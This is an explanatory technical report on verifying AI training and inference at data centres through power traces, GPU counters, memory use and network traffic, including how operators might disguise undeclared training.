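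To find the source of the swings, the same team trained three language models on a server with eight A100s and measured the GPUs' power ten times a second. One training step of RoBERTa, the smallest model, took about a second. Power dipped a little between the forward and backward passes, and further at the end of the step, when the GPUs synchronised. The depth of this second dip varied a good deal between training programs. The GPUs fell to 75% of their rated power with RoBERTa, 50% with GPT-NeoX and 20% with Flan-T5, which is no more than they draw when idle. GPUs account for about 60% of a server's power, so a fall from full rating to these levels would cut the whole server's draw by roughly 15%, 30% and 48%.

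The average level of power is a poorer guide than the swings. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered a server with eight H100s once a minute. Its median draw was 7.92 kilowatts while it trained a language model to answer questions about images, and 7.97 during a stress test that only multiplied matrices. Two runs that trained an image classifier drew 4.68 and 6.26 kilowatts, so the language model training was much closer in power to the stress test than to the other training. A verifier with one-minute readings can use only the level.

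The two image-classifier runs also show why it is hard to estimate the amount of computation from energy use. Both trained the same network for 200 passes over the same 50,000 images, so they did nearly the same useful arithmetic. The run with small batches kept the GPUs busy only 36% of the time and used 123 kilowatt-hours. The run with batches eight times as large kept them busy 77% of the time and used 30 kilowatt-hours. A verifier who assumed the same energy per operation for both runs would conclude that the small-batch run had done about four times as much computation.

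More recent accounts describe larger clusters. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes a power trace from a large production training job on H100s. Most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. According to the paper, a single data centre's power can swing by tens of megawatts in extreme cases. *EasyRider* (2026) states that large training clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds, at the end of a training step. Electricity companies worry about such swings because they can set off vibrations in generators and oscillations on long transmission lines. For a verifier, they mean that the signal is large enough to show up in the power supply outside the building.

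### Why training swings add up and inference swings cancel

A large training job has to keep its GPUs synchronized. In each step, every GPU processes its own part of the batch, and none can continue until they have combined their results, so the faster GPUs wait for the slowest. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls this bulk-synchronous execution. Because of this synchronization, every GPU reaches its low-power phase at almost the same moment.

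If 1,000 servers each vary their power draw by one kilowatt, the hall's total draw varies by one megawatt when they rise and fall together, but typically by only about 32 kilowatts when they vary independently.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the power draw of training servers rises and falls together. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion weights on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers, each with four H100s, and measured the processors' power every tenth of a second. The standard deviation of the total power rose in proportion to the number of servers, which is an eightfold increase from 2 servers to 16. If the servers had fluctuated independently, it would have risen only 2.8 times. The standard deviation covers the whole session, including slow changes such as the pauses to test the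 model, so it doesn't measure the once-a-second rhythm alone.

Inference servers do not need to stay in step. A server's power spikes while it reads a prompt, usually for less than a second, then settles at a lower level while it generates the answer. Prompts arrive at different times, so the spikes on separate servers rarely coincide. Patel (2024), the peer-reviewed version of the Azure study, gives this as the reason inference clusters have lower peaks than training clusters, even though single servers peak at similar levels.

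The cancellation depends on the servers being independent. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models a site with 240 inference servers using the timing of real requests to Azure, but starts each server at a different random point in the record so that their peaks don't line up. According to the paper, more synchronised requests would make the peaks coincide more often. In the Azure clusters, the short spikes cancelled because requests were independent from one second to the next. The daily rhythm remained because people tend to be awake and working at the same times, so requests were not independent from one hour to the next.

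Inference can also produce large coordinated swings when a single program runs it on many machines. Vercellino and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 16 servers and recorded total power that varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The widest swings came mainly from the evaluation phases, when the unfinished model generated test images, which is inference even though it was part of a training run. A large swing at a facility meter is therefore evidence that many machines are working in step, and training is the most common reason for that but not the only one.

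A real site also runs several jobs at once. According to *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model*, jobs arrive, occupy blocks of machines for hours or days, and leave. Each training job has its own cadence, and a meter on the whole site can register the largest one only if it stands out from the rest. Operators can also use batteries or extra computation to flatten the load before it reaches any facility meter. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed the training pulses on a region-scale cluster.

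### A simulated facility

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether they could identify a site's main workload, training or inference, from facility meter readings. They had no measurements from a real site, so they generated artificial power traces, each five minutes long with 20 readings a second.

Their model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of disturbances on electricity grids. Each run has a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 steps a second, and the length of each step varies randomly by about 10%. The job draws close to its peak power for 55% to 80% of each step and about 30% less for the rest, while the GPUs exchange their corrections.

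Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in the cadence, because the steps in real training aren't perfectly regular. A step can't finish until the slowest GPU does, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run. Such faults can cut the speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Daily temperature changes shift the speed by a further 1% or 2%.

The researchers had to write their own model of the power used by inference. It combines a steady load at half of peak power, brief pulses for prompts about every 12 seconds on average, and random fluctuations at all frequencies between 0.1 and 4 cycles a second. The fluctuations typically reach 40% of peak power before the model slowly varies their strength. They are this large because the researchers treated all the inference as a single server, so fluctuations from independent servers don't cancel out. This makes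 the test harder than it would be at a site with many servers. But the simulated inference never has a regular rhythm, which makes the test easier than it would be at a site where some inference does.

In every trace, the main job, whether training or inference, accounts for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the other 10%. Because these smaller runs are always present, a detector that responded to any rhythm would raise an alarm on every trace, so it has to respond only to a strong one.

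### Following a rhythm that drifts

When a load repeats at a steady rate, most of its fluctuation falls within a narrow range of frequencies and appears as a sharp peak, or line, in the spectrum. A job that takes exactly one step a second for five minutes produces a line at 1 hertz (one cycle a second). If the step rate drifts from 0.8 to 1.2 hertz during the recording, the fluctuation spreads over that range, and a spectrum of the full five minutes may contain no clear line.

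Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow faint, wandering tones. The program divides the trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and calculates a spectrum for each frame. Between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, each spectrum has 23 narrow frequency bands, 0.0625 hertz apart. For each band, the program calculates a contrast,

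L = ln(S/S̃)

where S is the strength of the fluctuation in that band and S̃ is the median strength across the 23 bands in the same frame. A band 20 times as strong as the median has a contrast of 3. Because the program compares each frame only with itself, a slow rise in the site's total power doesn't look like a line.

The program then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one band in each. The score of a path is

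V = [(L₁ + L₂ + … + L₃₆) − (m₂ + m₃ + … + m₃₆)]/36

where L₁ to L₃₆ are the contrasts along the path and m₂ to m₃₆ are the numbers of bands it moves between one frame and the next. The penalty for moving reflects the expectation that a real cadence changes slowly.

Suppose the line has a contrast of 3 in one band, then moves to the neighbouring band with the same contrast, while the old band falls to 0.5. Staying in the old band gives a total of 3.5 over the two frames. Following the line gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, where the 1 is the penalty for moving one band, so the path follows the line. Now suppose there is no line, and the next frame has by chance a contrast of 2 in a band three steps away. Moving there subtracts 3 from the total and gains at most 2 over a band of ordinary strength, so the path does not move there.

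There are 23³⁶ possible paths, or about 10⁴⁹, but the program doesn't have to try them all. For each band in each frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there and extends it to the next frame. This takes about 18,500 comparisons in total. The procedure is the Viterbi algorithm, which gives the tracker its name.

The tracker reports training when the score exceeds a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues chose the threshold, about 0.91, so that the tracker would flag as training 1% of the traces in which the main job was inference. In one example of inference, the best path scored 0.73 because it could connect only random peaks.

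In this simulation, when the operator wasn't trying to hide anything, the tracker detected every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, 99% at 0.8 hertz and 96% at 1.5 hertz. The hertz figures are typical sizes of the drift, and the largest is far more than the day-to-day variation described above. A simpler test, which looked for one fixed peak instead of following the line as it drifted, detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 59% at 0.1 hertz and 23% at 0.4.

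The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. Kimpson and colleagues used 200 traces of each kind, so a 1% rate corresponds to two traces, and the threshold depends on the few highest scores. Even if the rate is exactly 1%, an operator who ran only inference could expect about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods.

To judge a whole day, the researchers combined the periods. They compared each score with those of 5,000 simulated periods of inference and calculated

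p = (1 + number of inference scores at least as high)/5,001

and then a weight of 1/(2√p). The program multiplies the weights together as they come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A score in the middle of the inference range has a weight of about 0.7 and reduces the product. A score above all 5,000 has a weight of about 35, so two such periods in a row, starting from a product of one, are enough for an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, this test raised three false alarms. It also caught 87% of runs within a day when the operator used the most effective disguise the team found, although that disguise hid up to 73% of individual periods.

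The calculation assumes that false alarms in different periods are independent. If a site has an innocent load with a steady rhythm, each period adds to the evidence against the operator, so longer monitoring makes a wrong conclusion more likely.

### How fast the meter has to be

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each one over no more than half a second. Most electricity meters average over longer periods.

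Suppose a site draws 10 megawatts for 0.65 seconds and 7 megawatts for the next 0.35 seconds, and repeats this every second. A one-second average always contains 0.65 seconds at the higher level and 0.35 at the lower one, wherever it starts:

0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 7 = 8.95 megawatts

Every reading is 8.95 megawatts, so the trace is flat even though the load is jumping by 3 megawatts. Half-second averages that begin at the start of a step alternate between 10 and 7.9 megawatts, which makes the rhythm obvious.

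More generally, an average over τ seconds multiplies the size of a fluctuation at frequency f by

|sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|

which is zero whenever the averaging time contains a whole number of cycles. The table gives the share of the fluctuation that remains.

| Cadence | 0.1-second average | 0.5-second average | 1-second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hertz | 100% | 90% | 64% |
| 0.9 hertz | 99% | 70% | 11% |
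| 1.0 hertz | 98% | 64% | 0% |
| 1.5 hertz | 96% | 30% | 21% |

In Kimpson and colleagues' tests with 20 readings a second, the tracker detected 94% of training runs when the readings were averaged over half a second, but only 32% when they were averaged over one second. It still found some runs with the one-second average because their cadences were well away from 1 hertz, so the averaging removed less of them.

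The meter must also take readings often enough, even if each reading is instantaneous. At one reading a second, it measures a 1-hertz cycle at the same point every time and records a constant. A 0.9-hertz cycle appears as a 0.1-hertz cycle, which is below the range the tracker searches. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second and to chance level at one every two seconds.

Detection stayed close to 100% at two readings a second. This is surprising, because a meter needs more than two readings per cycle to record a frequency correctly, so a cadence of 1.2 hertz shows up at 0.8 hertz. The tracker still detects it, because 0.8 hertz is inside its search range and detection doesn't depend on the frequency being correct. Many instruments filter out fast fluctuations to prevent such false frequencies. A meter with a sharp filter of this kind would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover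 the whole search range.

The equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the signal. In simulations of a power supply that removed at least 90% of any fluctuation near 1.0 to 1.2 hertz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. A verifier would also have to test the power supply, because it can choose the meter but not the wiring.

None of these requirements is technically demanding, but they rule out the fifteen-minute totals on an electricity bill and most of the records described earlier, such as Latif and colleagues' one-minute readings and the ten-second averages from the Summit supercomputer.

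### Periodic loads that aren't training

The tracker detects a strong, slowly changing rhythm, whatever causes it. To find out how much this matters, Kimpson and colleagues gave the verifier three classifiers that were better than the tracker alone. Two of them combined measures such as the tracker's score, the strength of any fixed line and the similarity of one cycle to the next. The third, a random forest, used the shape of the trace. All three separated simulated training from simulated inference perfectly.

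The researchers then gave the classifiers five loads that don't train a model:

- a program that runs complete training steps but discards every update
- a program that calculates the corrections but never applies them
- a non-AI program whose power rises and falls like that of training
- a power controller that switches the load up and down 0.4 times a second
- inference with requests that surge 0.9 times a second

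Every classifier labelled at least 97% of the traces from each load as training. Most of the loads were altered versions of the training model, so the resemblance isn't surprising. The program that discards its updates has exactly the same simulated trace as real training. The result shows that the classifiers respond to the schedule of the work, but not how often such loads occur in real data centres.

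Some rhythms that could be mistaken for training probably do occur. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz, which is inside the tracker's search range. It came from the card's own power management and appeared whenever the load varied. It should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers on separate cards aren't synchronised. Across 10,000 cards, the power-management rhythm would be about 100 times as strong as on one card, while a training rhythm would be 10,000 times as strong.

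Some ordinary inference is a more serious problem for a verifier. Many operators read prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, and a busy group that only reads prompts keeps repeating the same forward pass. Offline inference, which works through a fixed set of prompts with no user waiting, does much the same. Kimpson and colleagues expect that both may have a cycle like training's, but haven't measured either. The evaluation phases in Vercellino and colleagues' Stable Diffusion run are a related case, because one program made many machines generate images together. Scientific simulations that repeat a fixed sequence of steps across a whole machine could also trigger the tracker.

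A faster meter wouldn't solve the hardest case, which is a program that performs the optimizer update and then discards the result. The chip's supply current is the same as when a program keeps the result, so even a board-level probe would label both as training. Kimpson and colleagues consider this a minor worry, because an operator who wants to hide training has no reason to produce false evidence of it. The loads that could get an honest operator into trouble are those that resemble training but serve an ordinary purpose.

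A verifier could deal with some of these by listing the known rhythms at each site and ignoring them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their own instruments. The verifier would need access to the site's equipment to compile the list. An operator who knew the list could also adjust a training run to match one of the rhythms on it.

### How closely the simulation matches real sites

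No one has yet tested the tracker on power readings from a real training cluster. The 96% figure depends on how well the artificial traces resemble real ones, and the training model is better supported by evidence than the inference model.

Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements, including reports from grid monitors that linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 hertz. A 30% drop in power during synchronisation is also consistent with the Azure tests, where the GPUs fell to between 75% and 20% of their rating. According to Kimpson and colleagues, Ko and Zhu reported that engineers found the simulated traces realistic. But Ko and Zhu couldn't compare the traces with real facility data, which companies keep private.

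The tracker's range of cadences is more doubtful. It searches between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, which covers steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Choukse and colleagues write that the drop in power can come once a second or more often in some jobs and once every few tens of seconds in others, depending on the job's size. A 10-second step has a cadence of 0.1 hertz, which is below the tracker's range.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. A 16-second frame holds 16 cycles at 1 hertz but fewer than two at 0.1 hertz. Fitting 16 cycles at 0.1 hertz would require 160-second frames, and 36 overlapping frames would take about 49 minutes instead of five, a small delay for a run that lasts weeks. A less capable meter would also suffice for slow steps, since a one-second average removes only about 2% of a fluctuation at 0.1 hertz. The researchers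 haven't tested the tracker in this range, where cooling equipment and changes in user demand might produce their own rhythms.

Nobody has compared the inference model with measured traces. This matters more than the uncertainty about training, because the inference traces determine the threshold. If real inference produces stronger or more regular rhythms than modeled inference, the same threshold will give a false-alarm rate above 1%, and raising it will leave more training undetected. At a real site, the verifier could set the threshold from the site's own readings, but only from periods that other evidence, such as an inspection, shows to be free of large training runs.

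Measurements from a single GPU can't show how a cluster's power varies during training. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, the GPU's power changed by only about 0.4% during each step, because a lone GPU never has to wait for others. They plan to repeat the test with many GPUs and an external meter but don't yet have the equipment.

The simulated case is also simpler than many agreements would be, because the site has declared inference as its main job and any strong training rhythm is therefore a violation. If an agreement lets the operator fine-tune models or run training below a certain size, the tracker will detect those rhythms too. The verifier would then have to match each rhythm to a job and determine how much computation that job has done, and the total energy gives only a loose limit on that amount.

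## Memory traffic and on-chip counters

A chip uses energy both to do arithmetic and to move data, and a power trace records only the sum. A verifier who also knew how many bytes the chip had moved could estimate the energy used to move them and subtract it from the total. Memory readings can also help identify the workload class, because training and inference often use memory differently. But the readings have to come from the operator's own chips.

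### Separating arithmetic from data movement

With a term for memory, the relation between energy and computation becomes

E = aN + bB + E₀

B is the number of bytes moved to or from memory, b is the energy per byte moved, and a is the energy per operation, excluding memory traffic. As before, N is the number of operations and E₀ is the overhead energy.

Suppose that each arithmetic operation takes 1 picojoule and moving each byte takes 40 picojoules (both figures are invented), and that chips A and B each draw 60 watts above the same overhead. Chip A moves 1.4 trillion bytes a second, which takes 56 watts and leaves 4 watts for arithmetic, enough for 4 trillion operations a second. Chip B moves only 0.1 trillion bytes a second, which takes 4 watts and leaves 56 watts, enough for 56 trillion operations a second. A power meter gives the same reading for both, although chip B computes 14 times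 as fast.

The result depends on an accurate value for b, the energy per byte. If moving a byte really takes 42 picojoules, chip A's estimate falls from 4 trillion operations a second to 1.2 trillion, while chip B's hardly changes. A verifier who only wants an upper limit can tolerate this error, because the difference of 2.8 trillion operations a second is less than 1% of an A100's 16-bit peak. The energy per operation is a larger problem because it still varies with the number format and the data.

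Liu and colleagues' accurate energy model for the B200 counted bytes as well as operations, so the approach works when the counts are right. Kimpson and colleagues list the location of the data as one thing a verifier could observe to tighten the bound on undeclared work, but they don't calculate how much this would help. It should help most with jobs that do little arithmetic per byte.

### From one user to a large batch

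A single formula covers both extremes of arithmetic intensity in a language model. Suppose one layer's weights form a square table with n rows, and the chip applies it to k tokens at once. This takes 2n²k operations. With 16-bit numbers, the chip reads 2n² bytes of weights and 2nk bytes of input, then writes 2nk bytes of output. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives

intensity = k/(1 + 2k/n)

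For a table with 4,096 rows, the results are:

| Tokens processed together | Operations per byte |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 |
| 64 | 62 |
| 256 | 228 |
| 1,024 | 683 |
| 4,096 | 1,365 |

Decoding for one user processes one token at a time. A training batch or a long prompt may supply thousands of tokens at once, so memory traffic can differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

The contrast shrinks when an operator serves many users together. On an A100, arithmetic becomes the limit for this layer when it processes roughly 160 to 220 tokens at once. A service decoding for 256 users at once is past that point, although reading each user's stored results still depends on memory speed.

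Prefill is even harder to distinguish from training. On an H100, Rahman and Tajdari compared the arithmetic intensity of training with that of 286 non-training configurations, and 101 fell within the training range. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly. Image-recognition networks entered the range as their batches grew, and one type was in it even with a single image. Decode remained limited by memory. A verifier who measured intensity perfectly could therefore recognise small-batch decode but would often confuse other inference with training.

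Memory traffic also depends on the type of chip. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) separates inference accelerators with very fast on-chip memory from those that rely on larger, slower memory beside the processor. The on-chip memory has 100 to 1,000 times the bandwidth, although the figures for the two types aren't directly comparable. A chip that keeps all of a model's weights in on-chip memory can decode with little external traffic, so a verifier couldn't apply a rule developed on GPUs to it.

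### How much memory a model occupies

The amount of memory in use is a clue to the model's size. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Training the same model usually takes far more memory. A common arrangement uses 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and four for each of two running averages. That comes to 1,120 gigabytes, enough to fill fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, not counting the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Storing everything in 16-bit form, without the extra copy, would halve the total.

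Serving a model can take as much memory as training it. With the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, the stored results for each token of a conversation take about 0.33 megabytes. For 200 users with 16,000 tokens each, that is about 1,050 gigabytes. The weights bring the total to about 1,190 gigabytes, slightly more than the 1,120 for training.

Fine-tuning can also use only slightly more memory than serving. If an operator applies LoRA to the 70-billion-weight model and trains extra weights equal to 0.1% of the original number, those weights add only 1.1 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, although the intermediate results still take up space. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that the base model stays the same from one step to the next during LoRA fine-tuning, just as it does between inference requests. LoRA also roughly halves the number of operations in the backward pass, to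 about as many as in the forward pass. The chip still carries the error back through every layer but skips most of the work of computing corrections.

A reading from one chip can mislead in either direction. If an operator spreads the 1,120 gigabytes of training state evenly over 112 GPUs, each holds 10 gigabytes, while a GPU that holds half of the model for serving holds 70 gigabytes of weights. To use the total, the verifier would have to know which chips are working on the same model.

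### What nine counters can distinguish

The nine counters in Rahman and Tajdari's study include memory in use, but none counts the bytes that move between a GPU and its memory. NVIDIA's documentation for *nvmlUtilization_t* defines memory utilisation as the percentage of time the chip was reading or writing memory. Continuous access could therefore register as 100% whether the data moved slowly or at full speed. Processor utilisation is similarly coarse, because it measures the share of time in which at least one program was running on the GPU, however few of the arithmetic units that program used.

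Even so, these counters carry a lot of information about the workload class. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop card with 6 gigabytes of memory to the data-centre B200 with 192. Of the runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference and 185 were other work. A random forest given 30 seconds of readings at a time distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and five seconds gave almost the same result.

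The forest missed 1.1% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. At that rate, a GPU that never trained anything would produce about 90 false flags a day, since a day contains 2,880 half-minute windows. These false flags would probably cluster in a few confusing workloads, so some operators would see hardly any and others many more.

Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from a run together when they split the data, but the forest could still train on other runs of the same workload. In a stricter test, they excluded the disguised runs and held out one ordinary workload at a time. Average accuracy was 97.6%, which suggests that the method doesn't need training data from the exact job.

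The classifier worked well on a new GPU model only when it was trained on suitable data. Training on one data-centre model consistently gave more than 90% accuracy on the other data-centre models, but a classifier trained on a consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, which is worse than chance. The cards differ greatly in memory and power, so a reading that indicates heavy use on a laptop may indicate light use on an H200. When the researchers trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was always at least 99.4%. They consider the weak transfer from consumer cards unimportant for governance, because a regulator could collect data from several kinds of chip.

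The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test inference services with many simultaneous users. This is the main gap, because large shared batches and long stored conversations make serving use memory more like training does, so the reported accuracy may not hold for a busy commercial service. The largest machine tested also had only eight GPUs.

### How much memory readings contribute

Rahman and Tajdari did not report a test with power alone. They mention using a second classifier, XGBoost, to analyse each feature's importance, but they don't show the resulting ranking, so it is unclear how much of the 98.2% depends on memory.

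The classifier calculates 166 features per window, 117 of which are statistics such as the average and spread of each counter. Others measure rhythm or growth in memory use. In the version the researchers propose to deploy, one forest separates AI from other work and relies heavily on levels, including peak memory use and power. Another separates training from inference using the shape and timing of the readings rather than their absolute levels, much as Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did with supply current.

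After some disguised training passed as inference in their tests, the researchers added cumulative energy and the correlation between power and memory as features. They later added the change in memory use during the first 30 seconds and the time memory use took to level off, because an operator can reserve memory before training needs it.

Combinations of features seem to matter. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results, reached only 89.8% on the same data. The researchers attribute the random forest's advantage partly to its ability to combine features, such as changes in power and growth in memory use.

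They also argue that energy use is hard to disguise, because training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same number. A verifier can't apply this ratio without knowing the number of tokens, since an inference job with three times as many tokens as a training job would use about the same energy. For LoRA fine-tuning, the ratio is closer to two.

An older study offers indirect evidence that power remains useful alongside other counters. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released records of 3,430 labelled jobs from a university supercomputer with Nvidia V100s in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. The task was to use one minute of readings from seven GPU sensors to identify which of 26 neural-network designs a job was training. Their best classifier was 93% accurate. It used only 28 numbers calculated from those readings,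 which described how much each sensor varied and how closely each pair varied together. In a separate classifier, the variation in power draw was among the three most useful features.

In the same study, no method did better than about 83% in the first minute of a job, probably because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network. The data set contains several GPU recordings for some jobs, and Tang and colleagues don't say whether they kept each job's recordings together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the classifier may have reached 93% partly by recognising particular jobs. All the labelled jobs were AI training, so the result can't show whether the sensors distinguish AI from other computing, although Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence that they do.

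### Counting bytes and what it costs

Performance counters give a closer measure of the byte count in the energy equation. They record events inside the chip, including bytes loaded from memory, for each kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU). *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counters to check AI models without examining the weights.

The number of bytes loaded during decode can be used to estimate a model's size. If generating one token for one user requires reading 14 billion bytes of 16-bit weights, the model has about 7 billion weights. The team's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests for whether a model is larger or smaller than a claimed size, with claims set 25% above and below the true size. Checking a minimum size could help a customer confirm that a cloud company isn't substituting a cheaper model. A maximum is harder to enforce because an operator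 can split a large layer into several smaller multiplications, a trick the repository also tests.

Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. Their 98.2% is for detecting training, which is a different task, so the figures aren't comparable. They also report that Wave adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. The delay comes from Nsight Compute, a tool engineers use to examine individual kernels. Reading the nine ordinary counters doesn't measurably slow the work.

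Better hardware could reduce this overhead. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes a system that compares a kernel's behaviour with a trusted recording of a correct run. With checks built into the chip, the average slowdown is 4.6%. But the system is designed to detect tampering with known kernels. To classify unfamiliar work, a verifier would need a different design and chips that contain the checks.

Fine-grained measurements of memory traffic can also expose a model's structure. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) describes an experiment that logged how quickly a small programmable chip read from memory. Changes in that speed revealed 73.9% of the boundaries between layers in six image-recognition networks. The experiment logged only reads because inference doesn't change a model's weights.

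Separate counts of reads and writes could help identify training. In the earlier example of an optimizer update with 16-bit values, the chip reads eight bytes and writes six for every weight. Decode reads the weights but writes only a small amount for each new token. The ordinary memory counter can't show this difference because it combines reads and writes. LoRA would also make the difference between training and decode much smaller.

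### Trusting the chip's own readings

Counters give more information than an outside meter, but the operator controls the machine that reports them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Even the H100 has no built-in log sealed against tampering.

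The risk of tampering depends on who is being monitored. A customer who rents GPUs normally controls only their own programs, so a cloud company can read the counters itself and have reasonable confidence in them. But when the company under inspection owns the machines, the software stack is entirely under its control. Rahman and Tajdari assume that hardware safeguards would protect the readings in that case. The verifier would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signatures that prevent readings from being substituted or replayed as they leave the machine, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program.

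An outside meter can check some of these readings. On a desktop computer running 13 undisguised workloads, Rahman and Tajdari found that

wall power ≈ 0.97 × reported GPU power + 76 watts

with a typical error of 38 watts. If the GPU reports 300 watts, the meter should read about 367. An operator who forged a report of 150 watts would leave 145 watts unexplained, nearly four times the typical error. The meter also registered activity outside the GPU. Some of the disguised jobs kept the ordinary processor so busy that the difference between wall power and GPU power rose from between 68 and 80 watts to between 180 and 230.

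However, the meter provides no direct check on how much memory is in use or how many bytes have moved, the readings that would add most to a power trace. A false reading on one GPU would also be hard to notice on a meter shared by thousands.

Monfared and colleagues propose a way to test memory without trusting any counter. The verifier places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory. At unpredictable times, it sends a new puzzle that the GPU can solve only by reading from that block, and measures how long the answer takes. If the operator has moved the block elsewhere to make room for other work, the GPU has to fetch the data over a slower link. On an H100, reading a 20-gigabyte block from local memory takes about 6 milliseconds, while fetching it from the host computer at 64 gigabytes a second takes about 310 milliseconds.

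A verifier could make training harder to hide by filling part of the GPUs' memory with random data, because a 70-billion-weight model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, while ordinary training needs 1,120. Suppose an operator declares that it is serving the model on sixteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. If the random data occupies 900 of the 1,280 gigabytes, the remaining 380 are enough for the weights and a fair number of users, but too few for ordinary training. The operator would lose memory that it could have used to serve more people, and LoRA fine-tuning would still fit.

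An operator could also get around the test by answering the puzzles with a second, undeclared GPU of the same model. Monfared and colleagues suggest using small differences in rounding to identify the type of chip, but these don't distinguish two chips of the same type. The researchers accept this limitation and describe their measurements as indications of use, not proof.

Manufacturers could instead build the checks into the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure hardware could count operations with performance counters or estimate them from power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses chips that issue certificates for the workloads they run, but notes that earlier attempts by hardware makers had exploitable flaws. It also considers the possibility of an operator mixing compliant and non-compliant chips.

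### Data and purpose

With trustworthy counters, a verifier might learn that a group of GPUs is training, roughly how large the model is and perhaps what type of network it uses, but it might still not know what the model is for. In MIT's data set, for example, more than 1,400 jobs trained a U-Net, a type of network that researchers commonly use to outline objects in images. The same design can outline tumours in medical scans or vehicles in satellite photographs, and the counter readings may be identical for both.

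A byte count also can't identify the training data. The two developers in the earlier example, whose runs differed only in their data, would use the same amount of memory and move essentially the same number of bytes in each step.

Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage that these measurements don't reveal content, because operators may accept monitoring that doesn't expose their weights, data or customers. To learn what the work is for, a verifier needs evidence about the content itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that issue receipts for the data each chip has processed and what it did with them. Other secure processors could combine the receipts and report only a conclusion, such as whether a training run followed an agreed rule. Some judgements, including whether a model is safe, may be too difficult to automate. A human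 inspector might then have to examine the underlying records, which would give the operator less privacy.

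## Network topology and traffic

Power readings and chip counters show how hard a machine works and in what manner, but the network carries the data it works on. A verifier can examine how cables connect the machines (the topology), how much data passes between them and in what pattern, and what enters or leaves the site. Training and serving once looked very different on a network, but large models have made them more alike, because serving one may now involve as much communication as training one.

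### Gradient exchange in training

Developers usually train a large model as several identical copies, or replicas, that each process part of the batch. Each replica calculates its own gradients, the corrections to the weights. The replicas have to add up their gradients before the optimizer updates the weights, or they would no longer be identical.

A model with 70 billion weights has 70 billion gradients, which take up 140 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers. One common method arranges N replicas in a ring and cuts each set of gradients into N pieces. The replicas pass pieces around the ring, and each adds its own numbers to the piece it receives. After N − 1 transfers, every replica holds one piece of the final sum. The finished pieces then go around the ring in another N − 1 transfers, until every replica has them all. Each transfer moves 140/N gigabytes, so in each training step a replica sends

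2 × (N − 1)/N × 140 gigabytes

The total is 140 gigabytes with two replicas, 245 with eight and 276 with 64, and it approaches 280 as the number of replicas grows. It depends on the size of the model and the number format, but hardly at all on the number of replicas once there are more than a few. The content of the training data doesn't affect it.

### What the wiring shows

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the speed of links between chips inside a server at terabytes a second, and of links between servers at around 100 gigabytes a second. Some newer machines extend the faster links across a whole rack. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, joins 72 GPUs this way.

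Suppose 2,048 A100s hold 64 replicas of the 70-billion-weight model. Each replica occupies four eight-GPU servers, and each step processes 4 million tokens. At 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak, the arithmetic takes about 6.6 seconds. Each server sends a quarter of its replica's 276 gigabytes, which takes 0.7 seconds at 100 gigabytes a second. If the links between servers carried only 1 gigabyte a second, the exchange would take 69 seconds, and the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

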